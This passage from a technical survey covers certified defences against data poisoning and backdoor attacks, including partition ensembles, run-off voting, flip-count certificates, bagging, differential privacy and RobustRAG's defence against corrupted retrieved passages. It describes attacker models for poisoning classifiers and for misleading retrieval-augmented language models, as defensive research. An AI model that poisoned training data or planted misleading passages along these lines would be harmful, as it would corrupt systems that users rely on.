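Certificates that don't use partitions have not clearly outperformed even plain DPA. *Abstract Gradient Training* bounds how far poison can move a network's parameters during training. On MNIST with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees than it did in every scenario tested. However, DPA's 3,000-model ensemble took about 20 hours, and Abstract Gradient Training took a few seconds.

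*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines DPA with random noise on the test image, which gives a guarantee even if the attacker alters both the training set and the test image. Its experiments use ordinary DPA, with 100 parts on CIFAR-10 and up to 200 on MNIST. Without the noise, its theorem reduces to the usual majority-vote condition that the winning class's vote share must exceed the rival's by more than 2R/N, where R is the number of changes and N is the number of parts. The theorem certifies the most probable class in a single vote, so adding a run-off would require a further argument about which classes reach the second round.

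The extension to graphs should be easier. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* assigns each link to a part by hashing the features of the two items it connects. Each link or label then belongs to exactly one part, so changing it affects only one voter, which is all the run-off certificate for DPA requires.

The run-off also hasn't been tested on a large dataset. Wang and Feizi say it improves the guarantees of DPA and FA, but they used plain DPA in their ImageNet experiments. Those experiments suggest a run-off might help, because the correct class was among the ensemble's top 100 far more often than it was the top choice. However, a run-off depends on how each base model orders the two finalists.

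Better base models may matter more than a better voting rule. The doubling from data augmentation in the Lethal Dose experiments is far larger than the run-off's gain of about 18% in the 250-part example. The two should be compatible, because the run-off works with any deterministic base model, but the search found no experiment that combines them.

Run-Off Election also competes with nearest-neighbour defences, which classify an image by the labels of similar training images. Wang and colleagues found that these tolerate many more poisoned samples than the usual DPA ensemble if the defender can accept low accuracy. DPA reached similar results when they used a nearest-neighbour method for its base models, so most of the advantage seems to come from the base learner. These base models abstain when no training image is similar enough to the test image. This would weaken the case for a run-off,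 since a model that ranks no classes can't help choose between the two finalists.

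## Can a base model's margin be turned into a number of poisoned samples?

A base model's margin can be turned into a number of label flips as long as the model's score is a sum of separate contributions from its training labels. For inserted samples, the available methods either handle only very small models or give loose bounds.

DPA and Run-Off Election do not need to convert margins into numbers of poisoned samples. They assume that one poisoned sample can make a base model output anything, which lets the defender certify a prediction just by counting votes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) call this the unit-cost assumption in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* and consider it too pessimistic.

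A large score margin doesn't refute the assumption. *Abstract Gradient Training* explains that an arbitrary inserted sample can have an unlimited effect on the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model's parameters. To convert a margin into a number of poisoned samples, the defender also has to know the most that one sample can reduce the margin.

### From flip counts to a certificate

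Mohgaonkar and colleagues solve this for label flips. ScaLabelCert computes how many flips it takes to change a base model's prediction, and EnsembleCert combines these counts into a certificate for the ensemble.

Suppose five models choose between two classes and vote four to one. An attacker must switch two of the four to reverse the result, so the vote certificate gives a radius of 1. Now suppose that switching those four models takes 3, 4, 6 and 9 flipped labels respectively. Switching the two that need the fewest flips takes 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is 6. The two numbers can be added because each label belongs to only one part of the training data and so affects only one model.

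Hammoudeh and Lowd had already proved this rule for two classes. With more classes, the attacker has more options, and EnsembleCert has to find the combination that needs the fewest poisoned samples.

Let ρ_i(c) be the smallest number of label flips that moves base model i to class c. This is 0 if the model already votes for c. Let x_i(c) be 1 if model i votes for c after the attack and 0 otherwise. The cheapest way to make class t win is the solution to an integer programme, which is an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers:

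minimise Σ_i Σ_c ρ_i(c) · x_i(c)

subject to Σ_c x_i(c) = 1 for every model i,

and Σ_i x_i(t) − Σ_i x_i(c) ≥ 1[c < t] for every class c ≠ t

The first line adds up the flips, and the second gives each model one vote. The third requires t to beat every other class, either on votes or on the tie-break. The defender solves the problem for every class except the current winner, takes the smallest answer and subtracts 1 to get the certified radius.

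Fifty models and ten classes allow 10^50 voting patterns, too many to check, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues require t to beat only the current winner. For a particular t, this may underestimate the number of flips needed, because a third class might still have more votes than t. That third class would then also have overtaken the current winner, so the same flips would already have changed the prediction. The smallest number of flips over all classes is therefore unaffected.

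The simpler problem is a multiple-choice knapsack problem. Each model offers the attacker a few options, each with a cost in flips and a gain in votes:

- A model that votes for the winner can switch to t, which narrows the gap by two votes. It can also switch to whichever other class is cheapest, which narrows the gap by one.
- A model that votes for a third class can switch to t, which narrows the gap by one.
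- A model that already votes for t has nothing to offer.

The attacker chooses at most one option per model and looks for the set of options that closes the gap with the fewest poisoned samples. Dynamic programming solves this exactly, and the time it takes for each class grows with the square of the number of models.

For example, suppose that five models vote for cat, two vote for dog and none vote for bird, and that dog wins ties with cat. Switching the five cat voters takes the following numbers of flips:

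| Cat voter | Flips to reach dog | Flips to reach bird |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |

Dog has to gain three votes on cat. Moving the first two models to dog takes 11 flips. Moving the first to bird and the second to dog takes only 2 + 6 = 8 flips and leaves cat and dog with three votes each. Bird can't win with fewer than 8 flips, so the radius is 7. A defender who considered only switches from the winner to the runner-up would wrongly certify 10. EnsembleCert therefore needs a count for every model and every class.

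### Counting the flips inside one model

ScaLabelCert obtains the counts from kernel methods, which score a test input by comparing it with each training sample. Suppose there are two classes, with labels +1 and −1, and let Q_i be the similarity between the test input and training sample i. A support vector machine (SVM), a standard kernel classifier, predicts the sign of

Σ_i α_i · y_i · Q_i

where y_i is the label and α_i is a weight that training chooses between 0 and a limit C. Flipping one label usually changes many of the weights, so the flips interact. LabelCert, an earlier exact method that ScaLabelCert builds on, has to account for this. That makes its problem NP-hard and limits it to a few hundred training samples.

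Mohgaonkar and colleagues remove the interaction by making C small. For each training sample, they add up the absolute similarities to all the training samples, and they require C to be at most 1 divided by the largest sum. Raising a weight then cannot make the SVM's training objective worse, whatever the labels are. Every weight therefore reaches the limit C, and the prediction is the sign of Σ_i y_i · Q_i.

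Each label now makes a separate contribution to the score. Let a_i be label i's contribution to the predicted class, negative if it supports the other class, and let S be the sum of these contributions. S is the model's score margin, up to a constant factor. Flipping label i changes a_i to −a_i and lowers S by 2a_i, so the prediction changes once the flipped contributions add up to more than S/2. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first changes the prediction in the fewest flips, and counting those flips gives the exact number needed.

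Two models with the same margin can need very different numbers of flips:

| Contributions | Margin | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 2, 1, 1, −2 | 10 | 2 |
| Ten contributions of 1 | 10 | 6 |

In the first model, flipping the label that contributes 5 only brings the margin to zero, so the attacker needs a second flip. In the second model, five flips bring the margin to zero and a sixth reverses it. In general, the attacker must flip more labels than the margin divided by twice the largest contribution. Rescaling all the scores changes the margin but not this ratio.

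The same method covers kernel regression, which fits the labels by least squares. Its score is always a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the images, so the defender doesn't need a small C. The regularisation strength λ still matters, because a weakly regularised model can depend heavily on a few labels.

In theory, an infinitely wide neural network trained with a matching loss behaves like an SVM or kernel regression that uses the network's *neural tangent kernel*. This kernel measures how similarly the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its parameters.

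With more than two classes, the model computes a separate score for each class. ScaLabelCert still finds the exact radius of a single model in polynomial time. However, EnsembleCert needs the number of flips that puts one particular class first, and finding this number is NP-hard. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore compute a lower and an upper bound on it. The lower bound gives a valid certificate. In their experiments, the two bounds led to nearly the same results, so the exact number would have improved the certificates little.

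A run-off might suit these counts well. Its second round depends only on which of two classes a model scores higher, and for these kernel models the largest-first method computes exactly how many flips are needed to reverse that order. A defender could then replace the vote counts in the run-off certificate with flip counts. The proof should still hold, because an attacker would have to meet the same conditions. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested only majority voting.

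### Fewer parts, larger radii

The experiments follow the SS-DPA setup, in which all the base models share features learned from the unlabelled images. For kernel regression with strong regularisation, EnsembleCert certified these numbers of flips in the median:

| Dataset | Few parts | Many parts |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (λ = 100) | 219 flips with 10 parts | 173 flips with 1,000 parts |
| MNIST (λ = 0.1) | 356 flips with 12 parts | 82 flips with 1,200 parts |

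The vote certificate cannot exceed 5 flips with 10 parts or 6 with 12, so almost all of the robustness in the middle column comes from the per-model flip counts. If the ten CIFAR-10 models are unanimous, the attacker has to switch five or six of them, which takes roughly 40 flips per model on average. Those 40 flips are less than 1% of each model's about 5,000 labels.

With 1,000 parts, each CIFAR-10 model has only 50 labels, and the advantage over the vote certificate disappears. The vote certificate is exact if enough of the winner's voters would switch to the same runner-up after one flip each, and in that case knowing the flip counts doesn't improve it.

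The comparison between 10 and 1,000 parts uses the same heavily regularised base model for both, so it shows only that 10 parts can do better than 1,000 for a particular base model. The 219 flips are not a record for CIFAR-10, because SS-DPA has a median of 392 with 1,000 parts, even though that median covers all test images and Mohgaonkar and colleagues count only correctly classified ones.

The result also depends on the regularisation. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, the median radius grew almost in proportion to the number of parts, as one would expect from the vote certificate, and the flip counts helped little. The trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. For SVMs with a small C, the median radius on CIFAR-10 stayed roughly constant until the two certificates converged. On MNIST it fell sharply at first and then levelled off.

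### Single models against their own ensembles

Across several datasets and types of base model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that one model trained on all the data had much higher certified accuracy than an ensemble of the same kind of model. On CIFAR-10, a single SVM certified some predictions against 1,000 label flips (2% of the training labels), whereas a vote among 1,000 models can't certify any beyond 500. On a two-class version of MNIST (digits 1 and 7), a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at an attack size where the best ensemble of such models had fallen to zero.

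Hammoudeh and Lowd give a likely explanation in their analysis of nearest-neighbour models. An attacker who faces an ensemble only has to defeat about half of the models, so they can ignore about half of the data. Suppose 1,000 labels each contribute 1 to the right class. Reversing a single model that uses all of them takes 501 flips. If the defender splits the labels evenly among ten models, reversing each one takes 51 flips. The attacker needs to reverse only five models if the rival class wins ties, which takes 255 flips, about half as many. The argument should also apply to ScaLabelCert's models, which Mohgaonkar and colleagues point out are equivalent to weighted nearest-neighbour models.

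Ensembles can still be useful. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's experiments on six tabular datasets, a single nearest-neighbour model usually had the largest radii, but the ensembles certified more predictions at small attack sizes, up to 3.5 times as many. The ensembles could use more accurate base models, such as boosted decision trees. A single model is the better choice only if it is accurate and the defender can certify it.

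### The price of an exact count

ScaLabelCert's counts cover label flips only. As in SS-DPA, the attacker must not be able to change the images.

For real networks, the counts are approximate because a network's output differs from the kernel method's. This gap shrinks slowly as the network gets wider, roughly in proportion to ln(w)/√w, where w is the width of the narrowest layer. The CIFAR-10 network had one hidden layer and no non-linear activation, so it could only compute linear functions of the features. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about deep networks trained from raw pixels.

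A small C can also lower accuracy when there is no attack. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested a range of values on CIFAR-10 and described the accuracy as still competitive. On MNIST the limit on C was in the hundreds, so they didn't consider it a serious restriction.

Certification is also slow. On CIFAR-10 it took about 5 seconds per test image with 50 parts and almost 2 minutes with 500. At those rates, the full test set of 10,000 images would take about 14 hours with 50 parts and up to two weeks with 500. A single kernel regression model trained without partitioning requires a table of similarities between all pairs of training images, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested such models only on the small two-digit dataset.

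EnsembleCert doesn't depend on ScaLabelCert, because it accepts any proven lower bound on the number of changes needed to switch a base model's prediction, including changes to the images. Methods that supply such bounds are hard to find.

### Inserted and deleted samples

The sum behind ScaLabelCert could be used to cover insertions. Suppose the features come from a trusted outside model and the defender scales them so that no similarity exceeds q. If C is small enough to allow for the extra samples, all the SVM's weights still equal C after the attack. Each inserted or deleted sample then lowers the margin S by at most q, so r changes cannot alter the prediction if rq < S.

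Mohgaonkar and colleagues don't prove this, but it follows from the same sum. The radius could be small in practice, because an attacker could insert mislabeled copies of the test image. Each copy would have the maximum similarity to that image, while most genuine training images would have much less.

*Abstract Gradient Training* is a more general method that applies to ordinary networks of finite width. Throughout training, it tracks a range for each parameter that contains every value an attack of a given size could produce. To limit the effect of inserted samples, training clips each sample's gradient to between −κ and κ for every parameter. Replacing n samples then removes n genuine gradients from the sum and adds at most nκ in either direction. After training, the parameter ranges give a range for each logit, and the prediction is certified if the predicted class's lowest possible logit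 is above every other class's highest.

A defender can turn this into a count by raising n until the check fails. Mohgaonkar and colleagues did this for label flips on CIFAR-10, using linear base models of finite width and a small number of parts. The counts don't vary by target class, but EnsembleCert still certified substantially more than the vote certificate.

The bounds are loose, however, because they assume the worst case for every parameter separately, and no single attack could achieve them all. *Abstract Gradient Training* reports that useful guarantees often require large batches or few passes through the data, and that they are weaker when there are many classes. On single models trained on the same CIFAR-10 features, ScaLabelCert certified considerably more label flips than the gradient bounds at every clipping level tested.

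Another obstacle is that the bounds assume every untouched sample stays in its original training batch. DPA sorts the samples in each part, so one insertion could push later samples into different batches. Assigning samples to batches by hash might prevent this.

Exact counts for general poisoning exist only for very small problems. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the attack, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Its solution is the worst possible attack, whether the attacker flips labels or replaces samples with arbitrary ones. They tested only linear models, on datasets with 80 to 320 training samples. On a dataset of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst attack only when the attacker flipped fewer than six labels.

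The solver still returns a valid bound when it runs out of time, and looser methods certified nothing in the same experiments. But a single poisoned sample might well switch a base model small enough for this approach, and the exact count would then be no better than assuming that one sample is always enough.

Some certificates don't give a number of poisoned samples. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) studies attackers who watch a model learn and adapt their poison as it does. Its certificate bounds the model's average loss over time when each new sample has a fixed probability of being poisoned, whereas EnsembleCert would need the number of poisoned samples that changes a particular prediction.

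For deletions alone, Hammoudeh and Lowd use a method that works with any deterministic model. They train the model once on its full part of the training data and once with each sample left out. If all these versions make the same prediction, changing that prediction takes at least two deletions. This method takes a lot of computation, because a part with 1,000 samples requires training 1,001 models, and proving that a change takes at least three deletions would require roughly half a million.

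If switching each model takes even two deletions instead of one, the radius roughly doubles. A defender who counted only votes would need about twice as many parts, each with half the data, to get the same radius. On a spam dataset where further splitting would have severely reduced accuracy, Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensembles with overlapping parts certified more predictions with these deletion counts than with votes alone.

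## Can average scores be certified when training sets are sampled at random?

Average scores can be certified if the defender trains each base model on a small random sample of the training data. A few poisoned samples can then shift a class's average score by only a limited amount, and the limit is the same for softmax scores as for votes. Whether softmax scores or votes certify more depends on how far apart the classes' averages are and how accurately a finite number of models can estimate them. Most of the experiments described below use votes.

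### Bagging as a certified defence

Randomising the training data to obtain a certificate adapts an idea from defences against altered test images. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used it to certify each individual prediction against flipped labels, and says that no earlier classifier had such a certificate against any type of data poisoning.

Bagging (short for bootstrap aggregating), a much older ensemble method, trains each base model on s samples drawn at random with replacement from the n training samples, so the same sample can appear more than once. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020), in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks*, proved that ordinary bagging limits the effect of poisoning. They define a class's probability as the chance that a model trained on a fresh random subsample votes for it, and the ensemble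 predicts the class with the highest probability.

Suppose an attacker replaces r of the n training samples. One draw avoids the replaced samples with probability 1 − r/n, so all s draws avoid them with probability (1 − r/n)^s. When they do, the clean and poisoned datasets give the same subsample, and the base model is unaffected. The attack can therefore matter only for the remaining share of subsamples:

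δ = 1 − (1 − r/n)^s

At worst, every model in the share δ affected by the attack voted for the winner before it and votes for the same rival after it. The winner's probability then falls by δ and the rival's rises by δ, so the prediction is safe if the gap between them was greater than 2δ.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, s = 500 and r = 10, δ is about 0.095. The winner's lead must therefore exceed 0.19, which it does if the winner has 60% of the votes and its closest rival has 40%.

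For replaced samples, this rule is the same as the certificate of Jia and colleagues, apart from a negligible rounding term. They also prove that it is tight, meaning that no larger radius is possible if the defender knows only the two leading probabilities and assumes nothing about how the base models learn. Their certificate requires a smaller gap if the attacker can only delete or only insert samples. Ten deletions require a gap of 0.095, and ten insertions require about 0.105. Replacements require a larger gap because each one removes a sample that may have supported the winner and adds one that opposes it.

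A replacement counts as one change in bagging but two in DPA. With 200 images per model on CIFAR-10, a unanimous DPA ensemble can withstand 62 replacements. Bagging could withstand 172 if every possible subsample led to the same vote, partly because several poisoned samples often land in the same subsample. Bagging also doesn't need hashing or deterministic training.

On MNIST, Jia and colleagues trained 1,000 models on 100 images each and certified 91.1% of test images against 100 poisoned samples. At that attack size, the winning class needs a lead of about 0.31. They report that three earlier certified defences, including the label-flipping method, certified no test images against as many poisoned samples on an easier version of the task with only two digits.

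### The same bound for scores

The argument also works when each base model gives each class a softmax score instead of a vote. The scores stay the same if the subsample contains no poison, and otherwise each changes by at most 1. Each expected score therefore changes by at most δ, the probability that the subsample contains poison, so the prediction can't change if the top class's expected score leads every other by more than 2δ. The smaller thresholds for deletions and insertions also carry over. As in DPA, raw logits would not work, because they are unbounded.

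The argument also covers the share of models that score cat above dog, which a run-off uses in its second round. A defender could therefore certify a run-off among bagged models, but would have to estimate more probabilities than for the majority vote that Jia and colleagues certify.

For softmax scores, the 2δ rule is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every affected model had a margin of 1 before the attack. If every model had a margin of 0.5, poisoning one could lower its margin by at most 1.5, as in the certificate for bounded scores in DPA, so the gap would only have to exceed 1.5δ. With subsamples of 500 CIFAR-10 images, this raises the radius from 28 to 40 replacements. Hard votes from the same unanimous models would give a still larger radius of 69.

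When the margins vary, the defender can assume that the attacker reaches the share δ of models with the largest margins. This uses the whole distribution of margins, not just its average, so the defender must also estimate the top of that distribution.

### Sampling error

The defender can't compute the exact averages, because there are n^s possible sequences of draws, so they train N models and use the results to find a lower bound on the winner's average score and an upper bound on the rival's. These bounds can fail, so the certificate holds only with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. DPA avoids this problem because its k models are the whole ensemble, not a sample from a larger one.

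The number of votes for a class follows a binomial distribution, so Jia and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are designed for such counts. Softmax scores need more general bounds. Hoeffding's inequality works for any independent scores between 0 and 1. If α is the accepted chance of failure, the margin of error is

√( ln(1/α) / 2N )

This ignores how much the scores vary. The empirical Bernstein bound uses their observed variance V:

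√( 2V ln(2/α) / N ) + 7 ln(2/α) / (3(N − 1))

With 1,000 models and a 0.1% chance of failure, the margins of error are:

| What the models report | Bound | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Votes, all for one class | Binomial | 0.007 |
| Votes, half for the class | Binomial | about 0.05 |
| Scores with any spread | Hoeffding | 0.059 |
| Scores with standard deviation 0.1 | Empirical Bernstein | 0.030 |
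| Scores with standard deviation 0.5 | Empirical Bernstein | 0.079 |

The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only when the standard deviation is below about one third. Even if all the scores were identical, its second term would leave an error of 0.018, more than twice the error for a unanimous vote.

Two ensembles with two classes show how the gap and the sampling error combine. In the hesitant ensemble, 840 of 1,000 models favour the winner, but their scores for it average only 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. In the divided ensemble, 550 models give the winner 0.9 and the other 450 give it 0.4. Each model trains on 500 of 50,000 images, and the radii come from the 2δ rule with binomial bounds for votes and empirical Bernstein bounds for scores:

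| Ensemble | Averages used | Gap | Radius if the gap were exact | Radius with sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | Votes | 0.68 | 41 | 35 |
| Hesitant | Scores | 0.20 | 10 | 7 |
| Divided | Votes | 0.10 | 5 | 0 |
| Divided | Scores | 0.35 | 19 | 13 |

In the hesitant ensemble, the scores vary much less than the votes, but this hardly helps. Sampling error reduces the gap by about 0.06 for scores and 0.08 for votes, and the difference between these reductions is small compared with the gaps. In the divided ensemble, scores do better because the dissenting models are less confident than the majority.

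Training more models reduces the error, but slowly. Halving the main term of either bound for scores takes four times as many models.

### Evidence from noisy test images

The best measurements of this trade-off are in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023), which studies perturbed test inputs rather than poisoned training data. In randomized smoothing, the defender uses one trained network to classify many noisy copies of a test image and averages the results. The certificate covers changes to the image up to a certain distance.

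Delattre and colleagues compare three ways to turn a network's logits into scores. Hardmax is the same as a hard vote. Softmax produces smaller margins but less variance. Sparsemax can give several classes a score of exactly 0, and its margins are between those of softmax and hardmax.

Their example of the variance problem is a score that stays close to 0.5 but falls above and below it equally often. Rounding it to 0 or 1 raises its variance to 0.25, the largest possible for a score between 0 and 1.

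For each test image, their method tries the three kinds of score at up to 50 temperatures on a first set of noisy copies. It picks the combination with the largest radius after allowing for sampling error, then certifies the image with a new set of copies. They compared this with an existing defence that uses the same networks but counts hard votes with Clopper–Pearson intervals. The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, with 100,000 noisy copies per image, were:

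| Distance the attacker can move the image | Hard votes | Selected scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.72% | 88.49% |
| 0.25 | 74.41% | 76.21% |
| 0.5 | 58.25% | 60.22% |
| 0.75 | 40.96% | 43.76% |
| 1.0 | 29.91% | 32.35% |

On ImageNet, the gains ranged from zero to 2.3 points. The method helped most under strong noise, when individual predictions vary most.

The comparison changes both the scores and the statistical bound, so it doesn't show how much each contributes. The method also chooses the scores separately for each image, and an attack could influence that choice, as with the temperature in DPA. A poisoning defence would have to set both in advance, which could remove some of the gain.

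Sampling error would also be larger in bagging. Noisy copies take little compute because they all go through the same network, whereas each extra sample in bagging requires training another model. With 1,000 models instead of 100,000 copies, the main error term is ten times larger and the second term of the empirical Bernstein bound is about a hundred times larger. Lower variance would therefore be more valuable, but the larger second term would limit how much it tightens the bound.

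### Adding noise to the subsamples

Plain bagging makes the same worst-case assumption about each poisoned sample as DPA, which is too pessimistic if the attacker can change images only slightly. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) therefore combines random subsampling with random noise on the images, the labels and the test input. The attacker has separate limits on how many samples to alter and how much to change each image, each label and the test input. The attacker can't insert or delete samples.

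An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea use it to bound how far an attack can shift the distribution of noisy subsamples. They certify the prediction if no shift within that bound could put the rival ahead of the winner.

There are a huge number of possible subsamples, but for a given type of noise, the bound depends only on how many altered samples each subsample contains. The framework groups the subsamples by that number, bounds the shift within each group, and weights each bound by the group's probability.

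In the earlier example with 10 altered images out of 50,000, suppose the attacker can move each image by no more than the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise and can't change its label. About 9% of the subsamples contain exactly one altered image. For those subsamples, the noise hides much of the change, so the expected score can move by at most 0.38 instead of 1. Across all subsamples, the average score can shift by at most 0.037 instead of 0.095, so the gap has to exceed only about 0.07 instead of 0.19.

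Without noise, the framework gives exactly the 2δ rule for replaced samples. It also reproduces the certificates of BagFlip, an earlier method that combines bagging with random changes to pixel values and labels. The framework lets the defender combine bounds for the separate parts, whereas previously each new combination of noise and attack needed its own proof.

The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the radii were much larger than those of plain bagging when the change to each image was limited to a distance of 1, but only slightly larger at a distance of 2. Noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, so plain bagging is better when the attacker can make large changes.

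The largest gains were against backdoor attacks that alter both the training images and the test image. On a two-digit version of MNIST, the method certified over 45% of test images with 2% of the training set poisoned. RAB, an earlier method that adds noise to the whole training set without subsampling, certified almost nothing when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Subsampling helps because each model trains on only a few of the poisoned images, so less noise is needed to mask them.

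Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only for tasks with two classes. Rose and Oprea explain that a model can recover an image's content from many noisy pixels, but each image has only one label.

In theory, the base models in this framework can output a score for every class, and the certificate applies to the expected scores. But in their experiments, Rose and Oprea count one hard vote per model and use Clopper–Pearson intervals. The results therefore show what noise adds to bagging, but they don't show whether softmax scores improve on votes.

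### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in the training set. It requires that changing one person's data has little effect on the probability of any result. More precisely, for any two datasets that differ in this way and any outcome, the probabilities p and p′ must satisfy

p ≤ e^ε · p′ + τ

where smaller values of ε and τ mean stronger privacy. (The usual symbol for τ is δ, which already has another meaning here.) The same condition limits poisoning, because the attacker's data can't change the results much either.

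*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses this to certify expected softmax scores. In federated learning, many users train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The attacker controls some users, who can each poison any amount of their own data or send the server arbitrary model updates. The server limits the size of each user's update and adds random noise.

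Let F_w and F_r be the expected scores of the winner and its closest rival. One malicious user can't change the prediction if

F_w > e^(2ε) · F_r + (1 + e^ε) · τ

Bagging's rule is the special case where ε is 0 and τ is the δ from the bagging bound, so the condition becomes F_w > F_r + 2δ. When ε is positive, the ratio between the scores matters as well as the difference.

The guarantee weakens quickly with more malicious users, because ε is multiplied by their number. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction is safe from any number of malicious users below

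K = (1 / 2ε) · ln[ (F_w(e^ε − 1) + τ) / (F_r(e^ε − 1) + τ) ]

With ε = 0.63 and τ = 0.0029, expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give K = 1.7, which certifies the prediction against one malicious user. Even expected scores of 1 and 0 give K = 4.5, which certifies it against only four.

Xie and colleagues tested these settings with 200 users and two MNIST digits, and certified predictions against up to about four malicious users. Accuracy without an attack was 97%. Stronger privacy did not always help, because the extra noise reduced the model's confidence and brought the two expected scores closer together. The best ε was about 0.63 for MNIST, 0.15 for distinguishing airplanes from birds in CIFAR-10 and 0.22 for classifying tweets as positive or negative. The certificate also covered fewer malicious users when the data was divided less evenly among the users.

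These experiments certify averaged softmax scores, estimated from 1,000 separately trained models for each setting. But the main results treat those averages as exact, and a separate analysis uses Hoeffding's inequality to allow for sampling error. The experiments compare privacy levels and training methods but don't compare scores with votes, so they don't show whether hard votes from the same models would certify more.

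A single pair of ε and τ also describes a training method's privacy only roughly. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* instead uses a privacy profile, which gives the smallest possible τ for every ε. The paper applies this to DP-SGD, which limits the size of each sample's gradient and adds noise at every training step. It also treats each combination of insertions and deletions separately, which gives a larger guarantee than one bound for all of them.

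The work reports better certificates for DP-SGD than those of Liu and colleagues (2023), and finds that they overlooked how poisoning affects each training step more as the number of poisoned samples grows. Its experiments use hard votes and Clopper–Pearson intervals, although the underlying privacy bounds also hold for scores between 0 and 1. Certifying DP-SGD this way still requires training many models on the full dataset, whereas bagging trains each model on only a small subsample.

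## Do scores help with corrupted features, retrieved text and richer outputs?

A run-off also improves ensembles whose models see different features instead of different samples, in some cases by more than ten points. For generated text and for predictions that contain several classes, the evidence is thinner, and some of the reported numbers are hard to explain. The four systems below differ in who votes and what the attacker can corrupt:

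| System | Voters | What the attacker may corrupt | What the system combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature Partition Aggregation | Models that each see different features | Features in the training data and the test input | Hard votes, with or without a run-off |
| RobustRAG | One language model, run separately on each group of passages | Retrieved passages | Next-token probabilities, or keywords |
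| Targeted Partition Aggregation | Language models fine-tuned on separate parts of a dataset | Fine-tuning data | Hard votes for tokens |
| Reliable prediction sets | Classifiers trained on separate parts of a dataset | Training and calibration data | Shares of the vote |

### Different features for each model

Feature Partition Aggregation (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2023) divides the features among the base models, whereas DPA divides the training samples. Every model trains on all the samples and their labels, but uses only its own features. For images, a feature is one pixel, so with 115 models on CIFAR-10, each model uses about nine pixels of each image.

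The attacker can change up to r features to any values, in every training sample and in the test input. For example, if each sensor in a network records one feature, an attacker who controls a single sensor can corrupt every sample. All of DPA's models would then train on poisoned data, but if the features are divided among the models, only one model uses the corrupted feature. The main version of the method assumes that the labels are clean, because every model uses them.

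One changed feature still affects at most one model, so the certificates for majority voting and for the run-off both apply. Hammoudeh and Lowd report these certified accuracies:

| Dataset | Models | Pixels changed | Majority vote | Run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 0 | 62.39% | 62.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 13 | 47.74% | 50.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | 115 | 39 | 19.67% | 22.64% |
| MNIST | 60 | 0 | 83.54% | 87.22% |
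| MNIST | 60 | 12 | 39.10% | 50.52% |
| MNIST | 60 | 20 | 16.08% | 23.91% |

The CIFAR-10 results resemble those for data poisoning, with gains of two or three points under attack and almost no change without one. On MNIST the gains are much larger and extend to ordinary accuracy, which the run-off raised from 28.13% to 48.33% with 240 models.

The paper doesn't explain this difference. With 240 models, each sees only three or four pixels, which are blank in many images. Such models may default to the same class, which could then win the majority vote on too many images. If the correct class comes second, the models that voted for neither of the top two can put it ahead in the final round.

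With a run-off, Feature Partition Aggregation also has a larger median radius than randomized ablation on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST. Randomized ablation is an earlier defence that classifies up to 100,000 copies of the test input with most of the features hidden. It covers only changes to the test input, and its guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty. Its median radius was 10 pixels on both datasets. Feature Partition Aggregation reached 11 on CIFAR-10 and 9 on MNIST with majority voting, and 13 and 12 with a run-off.

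On CIFAR-10, the choice of pixels for each model can matter more than the voting rule. Pixels have fixed positions, so the defender doesn't need a hash to assign them and can spread each model's pixels evenly across the image. With 25 models, even spacing raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 points over random assignment, while the run-off's largest reported gain on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points. With 115 models, the gain from even spacing was at most 5.8 points.

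### Retrieved passages

Many chatbots and search tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they retrieve passages from the web and give them to a language model along with the user's question. Anyone whose page is retrieved can therefore try to mislead the model. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups and runs the same language model separately on each group. The attacker may insert up to r passages with any content, at any rank, but doesn't change the model's training data.

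The model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each group of passages, it gives every possible next token a probability, and RobustRAG adds up each token's probabilities across the groups. If the highest total exceeds the second highest by more than a threshold η, RobustRAG outputs the top token. Otherwise, it outputs the token the model predicts without any passages.

Suppose each group contains one passage, and let L be the top token's lead when the defender counts only the passages that the attacker leaves in place. A corrupted passage contributes between 0 and 1 to each token, so it can change the gap between two tokens by at most 1. (The limit is 1 and not 2, as in DPA, because L already leaves out the passages that the attacker displaced.) With r corrupted passages, there are four cases:

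- If L > η + r, the lead stays above the threshold and the top token always comes next.
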